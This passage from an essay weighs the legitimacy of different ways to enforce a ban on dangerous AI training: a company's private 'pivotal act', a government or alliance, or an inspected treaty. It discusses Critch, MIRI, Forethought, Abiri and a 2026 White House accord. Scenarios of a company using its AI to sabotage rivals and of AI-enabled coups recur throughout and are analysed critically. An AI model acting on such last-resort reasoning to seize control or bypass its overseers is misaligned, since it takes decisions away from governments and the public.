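Different actors could enforce the same rule, such as a ban on training any AI above a certain size. A company could use its own AI to enforce it. The United States, alone or with allies, could use sanctions and perhaps military force. Or states could sign a treaty, let inspectors into their data centres and act together against anyone who broke the rule.

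| Condition | Private seizure | One government or alliance | Treaty with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic states consent | No, and their refusal changes nothing | Only those in the alliance | Those that join |
| Respect for basic rights | If the group chooses | Depends on the force it uses, though courts protect some people | Depends on how members treat states that refuse |
| Comparative benefit | Only if the AI obeys and nobody else could act in time | Only if it can stop foreign developers | Only if the major powers join in time |
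| Integrity | Nobody could enforce it | Courts and legislators can, at home | Members and inspectors can |
| Outside challenge | If the group allows it | Mostly by its own citizens | By members, and by others if reports are public |

The defender is right that a Brazilian has little say in a ban made in Washington. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar defect in the World Bank, which has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. American officials would answer mainly to Americans, but they could lose an election or a court case, and other governments could bargain with them. An alliance of thirty democracies would answer to many more of the people affected, though not to most of them.

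A government can also be secretive. In September, policy advocates sent President Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which objected to a confidential process and asked him to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review the most advanced AI systems. A state may have good reasons to hide the details of a dangerous model, but those reasons apply less to the rules it uses to review one.

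If a government enforces the ban by merging the leading AI developers into one national project, Forethought warns that a coup would become easier, because nobody outside the project would have an AI good enough to check its work, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. It recommends that courts, legislative committees and ideally allied nations oversee any such project, which could otherwise end in the kind of seizure it was supposed to prevent. The Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons, is a partial precedent for such oversight.

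A treaty does better on consent, though a long list of signatures can overstate how much consent it has. China's signature would add little democratic consent, but it would make the treaty much more beneficial, because a ban that left out China would leave much of the danger in place. A small democracy might sign only because it couldn't otherwise buy chips, and its consent would then count for less. But a state's refusal to sign wouldn't by itself make the treaty illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a body set up to restrain unjust wars wouldn't lose its legitimacy because a democracy fighting such a war opposed it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a democracy racing to train a forbidden model.

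The treaty has the best claim on nearly every condition, and the private seizure has the worst. The exception is comparative benefit, because a treaty gives no protection if governments won't sign it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the leader of the US delegation to the February 2026 summit spoke of "the rejection of global governance". Only feasible alternatives count against an institution on this standard, so defenders of a seizure make a relevant point when they say that a treaty is unrealistic. The argument about legitimacy is therefore partly about what governments can be persuaded to do.

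### Who should hold the switch?

Critch accepts much of the defenders' case for emergency powers. He thinks humanity should develop devices that can quickly destroy computer hardware, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. He prefers devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, because they would do less collateral damage than explosives or mass propaganda. But he opposes AI companies planning to build such devices themselves. Even if somebody needs this power, an AI company is a poor choice to hold it, because it competes with the companies it could shut down.

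Defenders of a private pivotal act tend to conflate the claim that somebody may need the power to stop a dangerous AI with the claim that the company with the best AI should have that power. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The company's engineers might still design the devices for stopping such an AI, just as private firms make fire engines.

Critch proposes a shared system in which several states and companies each build a part, and he calls this a *pivotal process*. It could end with the same devices in the same places as a pivotal act would. But each participant could refuse to do its part, and people could object to one step before the next one began.

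But spreading the work among many institutions doesn't guarantee legitimacy. Six AI companies could divide the project among themselves without asking anybody else. Their rivalry might stop any one of them from taking over, but the public would have no more say than before. Including institutions that answer to the people affected, and giving them the power to say no, makes the project more legitimate.

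Yudkowsky had complained that Critch's sketch left out the details, and he doubted that it was any gentler than a pivotal act. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he called the body that would run the devices a "world global dictatorship". He objected that any version that worked would need worldwide coercion, not that the plan was unachievable. Another participant worried more that if a careful developer had only a few years before others caught up, every extra committee might make a careless developer more likely to get there first.

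Critch's devices also show how hard it is to divide this sort of power. A software engineer in the same discussion asked what a system based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. Someone else pointed out that the detectors would need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and that an attacker might corrupt the updates. Even without an attacker, whoever wrote the updates would decide which computers to destroy, so a treaty that put the devices in forty countries but left the updates to one company would divide very little of the power.

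MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would turn to governments and seek an international agreement to halt progress on AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Later that year MIRI researchers published a draft agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training and monitor AI chips.

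MIRI's stated reason for preferring a treaty was feasibility, not legitimacy. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and a group can't carry out a pivotal act with an AI that doesn't obey it. So critics of private seizure can welcome the change but can't claim to have won the argument. If alignment turned out to be easy, MIRI's reason would become much weaker, but the critics' objections would be just as strong. MIRI hasn't given up on force either. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wants governments to make that threat under a published agreement, so that everyone knows in advance what would provoke an attack.

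### Rules without a public author

A published agreement between governments also differs from a company's rules in who wrote it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept laws partly because they can see them as their own, made and revised by institutions that represent them. No political community writes a company's rules. The company can imitate a court by publishing its principles, hiring professional judges and hearing appeals, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. Abiri thinks this may help justify how Meta moderates speech, but it doesn't explain why Meta should have so much power over speech. A group that had seized control of AI could likewise give a weather service a fair hearing about its chips without having any right to decide the case.

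Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition, not a moral right to rule. Almost anyone can win such recognition by following orderly procedures. He cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate, including online censorship, despite the lack of independent courts. People might come to accept a private group's rule in the same way. That would make ruling easier for the group, but it would be poor evidence of a moral right to rule.

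Abiri wants the important rules for AI to come from bodies that people already recognise as lawmakers. He wants officials to explain the rules in forms the public is used to, and people to be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. He also doubts that people everywhere would recognise a single global settlement, and suggests common rules with local additions. But a ban on dangerous training runs would fail if one country's additions permitted them. Each country could still decide how to share out the computing power that the ban allowed, and who would hear complaints.

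Forethought is more specific about what the rules might say. It is unsure which would work best, but its candidates include these:

- Private companies should not develop military capabilities that could enable a coup unless the government supervises them, and both legislators and the executive should oversee the government's own projects.
- Nobody should use AI for hacks that could enable a coup, including hacks against governments, AI developers and the organisations that oversee them.
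- No small group of executives should have much more powerful AI for doing AI research than everyone else does.
- AI systems should not help executives escape the oversight of their board.

A company preparing a pivotal act would have trouble following these rules. Sabotaging its rivals' computers would probably break the rule on hacking, and limiting the plan to a small group could break the rule on research. The rules would also apply during the preparations, when somebody could still stop the company. They would do less to stop a company whose board and staff all supported the plan.

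Someone also has to interpret such rules when a case is unclear. Forethought considers giving the job to a committee, but warns that the committee could stage its own coup if powerful AI systems deferred to it completely. Ordinary courts pose less of this danger because soldiers and officials would probably ignore a court that suddenly claimed the right to govern. The council of an AI treaty would need a similar limit on its power.

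### The White House accord

American practice is still far from either proposal. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

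The president is elected, so the accord is more of a public act than a company's own policy is. But no legislature adopted it, and the companies it covers could have declined to sign. Abiri worries about "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules that don't really constrain it. Calling a voluntary document a constitution invites that suspicion, even if every company that signed it was sincere.

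Forethought recommends both outside evaluators and stronger boards. Neither Basu nor Kanchwala mentions a rule about attacking rivals, a limit on who inside a company may use its strongest models, or a duty to inform Congress. The accord would therefore do little to stop a pivotal act unless an evaluator happened to notice the preparations and someone else had the power to act on the warning.

The evaluators are a weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who stand to gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real because a company that can choose its own auditor has a reason to choose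 a lenient one.

The accord is in one respect easier to defend than any of the three ways of enforcing a ban, because the companies promised to restrain only themselves and so needed no authority over anyone else. But it doesn't restrain developers who haven't signed, and a company that breaks its promise risks mainly its reputation. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which could eventually turn the companies' promises into enforceable rules made by public authorities.

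### When every lawful route has failed

Suppose a company has done everything its critics could reasonably ask. It published its evidence, let outsiders inspect its models, and argued for a law that failed to pass. It spent two years helping governments negotiate a treaty, but the talks collapsed over inspections. It offered its shutdown technology to a group of democracies, which turned it down. Next month a careless rival will finish training a model that really will kill everyone, and only the company can prevent it.

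Buchanan and Keohane think an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two of their conditions on rights, benefit and integrity. This is possible only if there is no feasible alternative, life without the institution would be sufficiently grim, and people have reason to believe that it has the means and the will to correct its failings.

The company meets the requirements about alternatives and grimness by assumption. It also has the means to correct its failings, but outsiders would largely have to trust that it is willing to. Its main failings are also different, since it lacks the consent of democratic states and nobody can effectively challenge it. A defender could answer that the requirement of consent is only a strong presumption, and that preventing the end of the world could outweigh it if anything could. That is a natural extension of their view, though they were thinking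 of institutions that protect human rights imperfectly, not of a company that no state can resist.

The company's case for acting depends largely on why the lawful routes failed. Overruling governments that never looked at the evidence is easier to defend than overruling governments that studied it and accepted the risk. If nearly all governments wanted a ban but one powerful state blocked it, the others could authorise the company to act, and the company would then no longer be acting as a private group.

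The company would also decide for itself when the lawful routes had failed, and companies might differ on whether that took six weeks or ten years. The company could reduce suspicion by announcing its criteria for failure beforehand, for example that no treaty was in force by a certain date and a rival had begun a training run above a certain size. But if it announced a deadline for attacking its rivals, they would know exactly when to be ready, and the announcement could start the race that Critch fears.

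Even a sound claim of last resort can stop being valid. Governments that refused to take over the shutdown technology in May might accept it in June, after seeing how close the rival came. They would then be a feasible alternative to the company, and the exception would no longer cover the company's rule. The company could also prevent any alternative from emerging. If it kept the only advanced AI and destroyed everyone else's chips, governments might never become able to take over, and the company could truthfully keep claiming that nobody else could do the job.

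The company would do better to stop only the rival's training run and then go straight back to the governments. They might refuse again, and another rival might start another run. The company would then have the same reason to act, and it might be right to act each time. If this kept happening, it would end up deciding who in the world may build advanced AI, even though it never set out to and the governments could have taken over that decision at any point.
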